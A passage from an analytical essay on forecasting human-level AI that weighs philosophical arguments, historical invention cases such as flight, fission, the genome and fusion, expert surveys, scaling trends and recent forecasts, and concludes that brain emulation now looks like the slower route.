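Kelly also lists inventions that several people reached independently, naming five inventors for the electric telegraph, four for photography and three for logarithms. Five people probably wouldn't have come up with the telegraph if it had required a unique stroke of genius. This suggests that somebody will make certain inventions once the ingredients are available, so an observer who knew the ingredients might have foreseen that the telegraph would be invented, if not when. But Kelly's list includes only successes, so it leaves out anything that had all its ingredients and still took another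 century. It also doesn't help anyone judge whether the ingredients for human-level AI are all available.

### Deutsch and Dreyfus

While Popper and MacIntyre discuss discoveries in general, Deutsch, who draws heavily on Popper, makes a claim about the discovery of how people create new explanations. He thinks that existing programs can't create them, and that nobody can write a program that does without a theory of how it is done. In his view, finding that theory is a task for philosophy, not for computer science or neuroscience.

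In 2012 he thought it plausible that human-level AI required just one more idea, though it would have to be one of the best anyone had ever had. He claims to know what the missing idea is about but not when someone will have it, and he doesn't conclude that human-level AI is far away.

The theory probably doesn't have to come first. Evolution produced creatures that create explanations without a theory to guide it. Deutsch himself holds that a universal computer can reproduce the behavior of any physical object, which includes the brain of someone who creates explanations. To defend the claim that the philosophical advance is necessary, he would have to show that nobody can copy a brain without it, which is a question about neuroscience and engineering.

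AI research since 2020 is also some evidence against his view, though not decisive. Programs have become much more capable mainly through more computing power, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts, and not through the advance he called for. He could answer that none of these programs creates explanations, and the argument would then depend on how to recognize one that does.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s onward, objected to using progress as evidence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

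Dreyfus's argument challenges predictions of whether and when a discovery will happen, rather than what it will be, if those predictions are based on progress so far. The warning is useful, but it doesn't explain how to tell real progress from climbing a tree to reach the moon. A satellite in low orbit is hardly any closer to the moon than a treetop is, yet getting it there was real progress. It moves at about 8 kilometres per second and would need about 11 to reach the moon, so engineers know what is left to do. Early steps are good evidence when people know how they relate to the later ones. Otherwise, Dreyfus is right that success so far is little evidence of how much remains.

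### Flight and fission

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued from history that important technologies often seem decades away until a few years before they arrive, even to the people who are about to build them. He thought nobody was likely to know what was still missing for AGI until it had been built, and that people could rarely forecast the arrival of a technology with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

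He gave two main examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and he supervised the first one in 1942.

Both quotations are roughly accurate, but they are weaker than they sound. Wright's comes from a 1908 speech in which he recalled making the remark. In another version, from a biography his brother Orville authorized, he said people would not fly for a thousand years. When he made the remark, he was on his way home from a disappointing summer of glider tests, so he was probably expressing a mood more than making a forecast.

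Fermi's figure comes from a story that Leo Szilard told later. Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he answered ten percent. "90% confident that it was impossible" is a fair conversion, but it makes a quick guess sound like a firm conviction. The news of fission was only weeks old, and nobody had yet measured whether a splitting uranium atom releases spare neutrons. Within about two months, experiments by Fermi's group and others showed that it does. Yudkowsky also recalled that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission was fifty years off, but Yudkowsky said he hadn't kept the citation, so this example deserves little weight.

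Both men were waiting mainly for experimental results rather than a new concept. The Wrights' gliders had produced much less lift than the published figures predicted. In the autumn of 1901 the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested about two hundred wing shapes, and got figures they could trust. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He needed an element that would release more than one neutron when a neutron hit it. He tried the wrong ones, and in December 1938, the month chemists in Berlin split uranium, he wrote to the British Admiralty that his patent was no longer worth keeping.

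A chain reaction keeps going only if

k ≥ 1

where k is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another fission. Szilard understood this condition years in advance, but he couldn't have worked out the value of k by thinking about it. It depended on how uranium behaves and even on the purity of the graphite that slowed the neutrons. German physicists tested impure graphite, found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to scarce heavy water instead.

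These cases are good evidence that experts can badly misjudge when a success will come, even shortly before it does, but they are weaker evidence that nobody can know what is needed. Szilard, for example, knew what he was looking for but didn't know whether it existed.

Yudkowsky also chose examples of people who turned out to be wrong. He accepted that others said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but argued that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether success is near or far. If experts say it about equally often in both cases, their saying it is hardly evidence of anything. This is a strong reply to researchers who offer their own bafflement as proof that human-level AI is far off, but it doesn't support the view that human-level AI is near.

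Yudkowsky had other reasons to distrust researchers' forecasts. He argued that the date human-level AI arrives depends on the people who know the most, so an average researcher's sense of difficulty isn't a good guide. He also thought researchers tend to judge the future by today's tools. He asked people on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had only just managed with neural networks. The most common answer was five.

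At a conference, after most of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A recent result had been 50 or 60%. The Winograd forecast seems to have held, but only narrowly, since a program passed 90% before the end of 2019.

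Yudkowsky's central claim was that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI. In a 1968 experiment, students sat in a room that filled with smoke. Three quarters of those who were alone responded, but only a tenth did when two actors beside them pretended not to care. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected every sign of AGI to remain open to dispute until AGI itself arrived. He may be right, but his claim is about whether people will agree. Some people might correctly see human-level AI coming and fail to convince the rest.

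He also expected that after each breakthrough people would still not know how many more they needed. Even a perfectly sensible forecaster can be in this position. Imagine rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the 1 appears. But the person rolling the die does know something useful, because the chance of a 1 within 60 rolls is

1 − (19/20)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

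Someone rolling a die until a particular side comes up can't know the date when it will happen, but she can give a good estimate of the chance that it will happen by any date if she knows how many sides the die has. Nobody knows the equivalent number for AI.

### The genome and fusion power

The Human Genome Project is the obvious example of a project whose planners did forecast the time and cost well. Its American planners expected it to take 15 years from 1990 and to cost about $3 billion. Its leaders announced the finished sequence in April 2003, two years early and slightly under budget.

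The planners of the Human Genome Project did not have everything they needed in 1990. The longest genome sequenced by then belonged to a virus and was more than ten thousand times shorter than the human genome. The plan also depended on improvements that nobody had yet made to bring the price of sequencing down to about 50 cents per letter. But the planners knew roughly how many letters there were, they had a method that worked, and each letter they read brought them closer to finishing.

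The "finished" genome also lacked about 8% of the sequence, mostly repetitive stretches that researchers could not read until 2022. The project promised only the sequence. Biologists are still working out what much of it does, and nobody reliably estimated what that work would cost.

Fusion power has been hard to predict, even though physicists understood the basic principle by the end of the 1930s, the sun runs on it, and the United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory first got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered, about 3.1 megajoules from 2.1, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, a large international reactor in France, was originally due to start in 2016, but in 2024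 its managers moved the start of research to 2034.

The sun proves that fusion is possible, but engineers can't copy it because it confines its fuel with its own gravity. A cubic metre of its core also produces only about 300 watts, about as much as a compost heap of the same size. A power plant needs a much faster reaction at about ten times the temperature, and it has to hold the fuel with magnets or compress it with lasers. Hot fuel escaped from magnetic fields in ways physicists hadn't expected, and they had to study these one after another.

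A lack of money also explains part of the delay. In 1976 American energy officials published a plan for fusion with several levels of funding. They expected the highest to produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990 and the lowest never to produce one. From the 1980s, actual spending was below the lowest level, so we don't know whether their forecast for higher funding was right.

| Project and date of forecast | What people already had | What they still needed | Forecast and result |
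|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901 | Gliders, light engines, birds to watch | Better control and reliable figures for lift | Wright expected 50 years, and it took two |
| Uranium chain reaction, early 1939 | The concept, and proof that uranium splits | Enough spare neutrons | Fermi gave it 10%, and it worked in 1942 |
| Human genome, 1990 | A working method and the approximate number of letters | Cheaper sequencing and a great deal of repetition | Planners expected 15 years, and it took 13 |
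| Fusion power, 1955 | The principle, the sun, a bomb | A way to hold very hot fuel | Bhabha expected a method in 20 years, and no power plant exists yet |

People can schedule the work of measuring, but not the favorable results that some projects need. The genome project would have succeeded whatever the letters turned out to be, whereas Fermi's reactor could work only if the measurements came out favorably. Wright and Fermi also lacked measurements, and they were wrong about the date, so a project isn't predictable just because it needs measurements rather than ideas.

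### Where emulation still needs ideas

The emulation argument is an attempt to replace unknown ideas about intelligence with measurements of a brain. Popper's and MacIntyre's objections do not apply where this succeeds, because nobody has to predict a new concept. But emulation faces the same uncertainty as any other route wherever it still depends on unknown ideas or on a favorable answer to an open question.

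Mapping the human brain's wiring is much like sequencing the human genome. Researchers know roughly how many neurons there are, their methods work on smaller brains, and the map will be usable whatever it contains. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly brain that researchers have mapped, a much bigger jump than the genome project faced in 1990. The bigger jump makes the cost harder to predict, but it doesn't obviously require an idea that nobody can describe.

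The rules that neurons follow are more like Szilard's missing element. Researchers know what form the answer should take and can test whether a proposed answer is good, but they don't know whether they can find one for every cell. The same is true of the plasticity rules. As for scale separation, if no computer could run a detailed enough copy, the project would fail however carefully researchers scanned the brain.

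Popper's argument applies most clearly to mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers can set aside time and money for surprises, but they can't name them in advance. So they can't be sure that their list of the brain's important parts is complete until a copy works.

Researchers could find out a lot about what emulation needs before a human copy is nearly built, because they could copy a simpler brain first. A model of a fly might pass demanding tests, including tests of learning, while a human copy was still decades and many billions of dollars away. Dreyfus would warn them not to assume that whatever is enough for a fly is enough for a person, and he would have a point, since so much more of a mammal's behavior depends on learning. A mouse would be better evidence. Still, emulation differs from Yudkowsky's puzzle, in which nobody knows what is missing until the last piece is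 in place, because researchers copying a brain can at least count the parts they can see.

### What follows from not knowing

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander argues that if people have no idea when something will happen, it may happen soon. Some people agree that nobody knows how far off human-level AI is, yet conclude that it must be far off. Alexander describes a general version of this mistake, in which people reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He writes that people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, and that GPT-4 then sort of qualified as the kind of AI most of them had said was decades away.

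In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he makes the same complaint about some of Cotra's critics. They noticed that her forecast could be wrong and took this as a reason to keep believing that nothing unusual would happen. But the forecast could also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using ranges instead would have made very early dates look more likely, and probably very late ones too.

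The opposite mistake is to conclude that human-level AI is probably one idea away because nobody can rule it out. The number of missing ideas is unknown, so it could be one or thirty. Deutsch's remark about a single idea could tempt people into this mistake, although he didn't draw that conclusion.

Not knowing doesn't even determine a probability. Suppose someone is sure only that human-level AI will take between 1 and 100 years. If she treats every year as equally likely, the chance that it arrives within ten years is

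(10 − 1) ÷ (100 − 1) ≈ 9%

But she might treat each factor of ten as equally likely, so that a wait of 1 to 10 years is as probable as one of 10 to 100. Then the chance is 50%. Both assumptions are reasonable given how little she knows, and she can't choose between them without knowing something about how projects like this usually go.

Past failures can provide some of that knowledge. Return to the die, and suppose that it has either 20 sides or 1,000, with equal chances at first. After 60 rolls without a 1, the chance that it has only 20 sides is

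0.95⁶⁰ ÷ (0.95⁶⁰ + 0.999⁶⁰) ≈ 0.05

A long run of failures is a good reason to think that a problem is hard, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of serious attempts rather than the number of years. Decades of AI research on slow computers may have included fewer serious attempts than a few recent years of research on fast ones.

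## How well researchers have foreseen the route so far

People have been publishing dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range.

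The predicted years often differed by half a century. According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away, and this had some support, since 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Another joke, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, had less support. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

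Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and they had forecast waits similar to those in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a bad sign for the predictions still open. But the failed predictions were bound to be ones that gave fairly short waits, because a prediction made in 1970 that AI would take a century hasn't had time to fail. Repeatedly predicting "twenty years" can also be reasonable. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, waiting for one particular number, can correctly expect to wait another twenty years after every unsuccessful roll.

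The most striking finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. The column they seem to have used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument, so Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

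Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although there are few predictions in each. The difference doesn't show that the experts were right, because people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. We'd therefore expect AGI researchers to give early dates whether or not they know anything special.

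A poll avoids part of this problem because it also reaches people who would never publish a date. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists about when computers would show adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. One chose 10 years, 17 chose 20 years, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose more than 50. About 70% therefore expected it to take much longer than 20 years, and they were right. The field's reputation for overoptimism may come partly from who was willing to publish a date.

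Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting contribution is probably their distinction between "grind" and insight. They argued that people forecast hard work fairly well but can't forecast new ideas, so a prediction based on grind is believable only if its author shows that grind is all that remains. They thought the case for brain emulation was one of the few that showed this convincingly. That looks too generous now, because nobody knows whether researchers can find the rules that neurons follow through hard work alone.

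### Which approaches the experts expected

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 people and getting 170 replies. They first asked which research approaches might contribute the most to building a machine that could carry out most human professions, and respondents could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked. They then asked when such a machine would exist.

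| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Methods that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Overall, 29% of respondents chose emulation, including 46% of those who had attended conferences on AGI but none of the 100 most cited authors in AI. It was the only option on which the groups differed significantly.

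Only 29 of those 100 authors replied, so the zero is an imprecise estimate of support in the whole group. If 10 of the 100 had favored emulation and replying was a matter of chance, the probability that none of the 10 would be among the 29 is about 3%. Support in the whole group was therefore probably below 10%, but not necessarily zero. The respondents also said only that emulation wasn't among the most promising approaches, not that it was impossible. The people who came to the AGI conferences, on the other hand, were probably more interested in emulation than most, because Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organized the conferences in Oxford, where Bostrom and Sandberg had written their report on it.

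Müller and Bostrom also looked for a link between the approaches respondents selected and the dates they gave, and found none. This casts some doubt on the dates, because someone who expects to copy a brain should have different reasons for a date than someone who expects to write a clever program, and their dates would probably differ too. Perhaps most respondents chose a date by feel and never worked it out from a route.

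AI developers have since relied mainly on neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. Between 35% and 40% of respondents ticked each of these, so at most 35.5% can have ticked all three. Even that figure overstates their foresight, since the average respondent ticked nearly five options. Still, a good many experts recognized that these things would matter. The list of options didn't mention training on text or reinforcement learning.

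### The route that AI took

Developers build today's leading systems in two main stages. They first train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Then they use reinforcement learning, rewarding the network for giving useful answers and solving problems correctly.

Several people foresaw parts of this route. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, announced a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. To compress text well, a program has to predict it well, and Hutter thought this would take intelligence. At a conference in 2016, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict without labels was most of the cake, he said, and reinforcement learning was just the cherry on top.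 Developers later took a fairly similar approach with text.

It's much harder to find anyone who foresaw the whole combination long before it worked. Even researchers who saw language models improve didn't conclude that human-level AI was closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares surveys of machine learning researchers from 2016 and 2019. The year by which they gave even odds of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Their dates for human-level AI stayed about the same, and in one comparison moved later, from 2062 to 2076, so they seem to have treated writing as just one skill among many.

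Others denied that anything like this route would work. Deutsch thought that programs needed a philosophical theory of creativity first, and Yudkowsky suspected that models like GPT-3 would soon stop improving. Dreyfus was right that programs made of handwritten rules would disappoint, but ruling out that approach didn't show which other one would work.

Neuroscience contributed some of the earliest ideas. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the artificial neuron on a very simplified real one in 1943, and studies of the cat's visual cortex inspired a type of network that became the standard for recognizing images. Since then, neuroscience has contributed less than the experts of 2012 expected. Nobody has shown that brains learn by backpropagation, the method developers use to adjust a network's connections, and engineers designed the transformer in 2017 to translate languages. In reinforcement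 learning, the influence partly ran the other way. Computer scientists developed one of its central algorithms first, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found dopamine cells whose firing resembled it.

The builders of these systems took a rough idea from the brain and worked out the rest by experiment. They needed neither a connectome nor a plasticity rule measured in a living brain. This is what one would expect from Tyler's comparison with aeroplanes, although there is not yet agreement that the systems have reached human level.

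### What was easy to foresee, and what wasn't

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the error of a language model falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. Roughly,

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

where L measures how badly the model predicts the next word, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by

10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89

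which is a reduction of 11%. The relationship held over many factors of ten, so anyone could extend the line and estimate the error of a model that nobody had trained.

But people mostly want to know what a model can do, and they can't tell from the line what an 11% lower error will let it do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Models improved sharply at this once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. Nobody could have worked out that way of prompting from the line. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

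Forecasters have also underestimated trends they knew about. In October 2026, Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In August 2025 he had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he had expected faster progress than most of the other forecasters on the same panel. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts were closer, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

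One of Todd's explanations is that people mistake exponential growth for linear growth. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points every six months will predict 10%. The doubling has to slow down before the score reaches 100%, but by then the linear forecast is far too low.

The biggest miss was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the solution, and Todd expects that validation could take years. If the solution is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Even specialists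 had disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

Many forecasts have erred in the opposite direction, by expecting progress too soon. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as wrong. The wrong ones include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and a forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site chooses the most prominent claims, so its failure rate of four in five does not represent forecasts in general.

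In these cases, AI has tended to pass exams sooner than forecast but take longer than forecast to do jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar complaint about a popular measure from the research organization METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a chosen success rate. Most of the forecasters Todd looked at expected this to reach three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and AI got there in April. Naam replies that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work, and that at OpenAI the length grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a computer can mark the METR tasks as right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way. But anyone extending the METR trend to human-level AI has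 to decide whether the gap will close, and they can't work that out from the trend itself.

### What is still missing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers in March 2025. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging the approaches of early 2025, and developers keep changing their methods, so the majority could be right and human-level AI could still arrive soon.

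A smaller poll from October 2026 shows how these views can go together. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on 103 researchers who answered questions from the publication Cybernews. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. Some 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% said current methods were enough. Yet 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% within three to five. That makes 66% who expected it within five years or thought it was here, so the overlap with those who want a breakthrough is at least

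66.0% + 52.4% − 100% = 18.4%

So nearly a fifth of them expect someone to discover an unknown idea fairly soon. Popper's argument doesn't rule this out, since they aren't saying what the idea is, but it's hard to see what they could base the timing on.

LeCun, one of the best-known doubters, argues that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. He wants systems that learn a model of the world from sources such as video and use it to plan. He predicted the general approach quite well, but he rejects language models, which have been its most successful version.

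Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, is more optimistic about the date but also thinks AI still lacks some abilities it needs. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he named learning continuously from experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning. Continuous learning is roughly what plasticity provides in a brain, and the models of brains lack it too.

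His predicted dates have quickly moved earlier. In December 2025 he said five to ten years, in May 2026 he said around 2030 or sooner, and in October 2026 he said 2028 or 2029. He has also admitted that he used some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention, which is a reason not to treat everything he says purely as a forecast.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several current forecasts and asks how anyone will score them. The table adds Hassabis and an older statement by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. The definitions for both come from Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

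| Forecaster and date | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027–2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that can replace the human coders at an AI company | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
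| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median) |

Kokotajlo's and the panel's forecasts are 22 years apart, but they are forecasts of different things. An AI could take over a company's programming long before it could outdo a leading lawyer at an affordable price. Kokotajlo thinks the first would speed up AI research and soon lead to the second, and much of the real disagreement is about that step. The panel's median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered about 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

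Hassabis's definition may be the hardest to meet, since very few people could pass the test he has proposed. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the forecaster's expertise. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave even odds that every occupation could be automated by 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers were 69 years apart.

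Since then, forecasts have kept getting earlier. Croxton (November 2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI, which would exceed even the best people, might arrive as soon as 2027. Their main reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. They may be right, but the people who gave the earliest dates in the past also had reasons for them.

### Emulation now looks like the slower route

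About a decade ago, it wasn't clear whether emulation or other AI would come first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of Bostrom's book, says the technologies for emulation looked attainable by very roughly mid-century. The most cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI by any route.

Since then the dates for AI have mostly moved earlier, and those for emulation haven't moved as much. The median date neuroscientists gave for a human emulation was 2125, 75 years later than even the Forecasting Research Institute panel's date for AI. It isn't certain that AI will come first. If Schons's date of the late 2040s for emulation and the panel's date for AI were both right, the two would arrive at about the same time, but most forecasters would then be wrong about at least one of them.

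Brain-modeling researchers don't seem to expect a shortcut. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2026 review in which a team led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argues that measurement limits such models more than computing does. The team expects builders to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistical estimates and scans of the whole brain, rather than map every synapse. Zhang's team is discussing a "digital twin", a model that represents one living person and changes as that person does. Human-level AI doesn't require that, since a copy of any capable person, living or dead, would be enough. A copy filled in with statistics might also work, if the builders knew which details they could safely average.

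Emulation still puts a floor under the probability of human-level AI, but for most forecasters the floor has stopped mattering. Take the neuroscientists' 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. Someone who gives other routes a 70% chance by then, and treats the two as independent, gets

1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.73

Adding emulation raises the total by three points. A sceptic who gives the other routes only 5% gets

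1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.15

which is nearly three times as high as before. So the emulation argument is now of most use against people who are confident that nothing else will work. It gives LeCun, for instance, a reason to expect human-level AI eventually even if nobody has the ideas he thinks are missing, provided that copying a brain turns out to be feasible.

An estimate of the effort needed to emulate a brain is of little use to people who expect to build human-level AI sooner by other means. The estimate will matter again if current AI methods stall, but emulation researchers may not be ready by then. People who expect AI to arrive by other means have less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on scanning brains, and without that money the expected dates for emulation will slip further.
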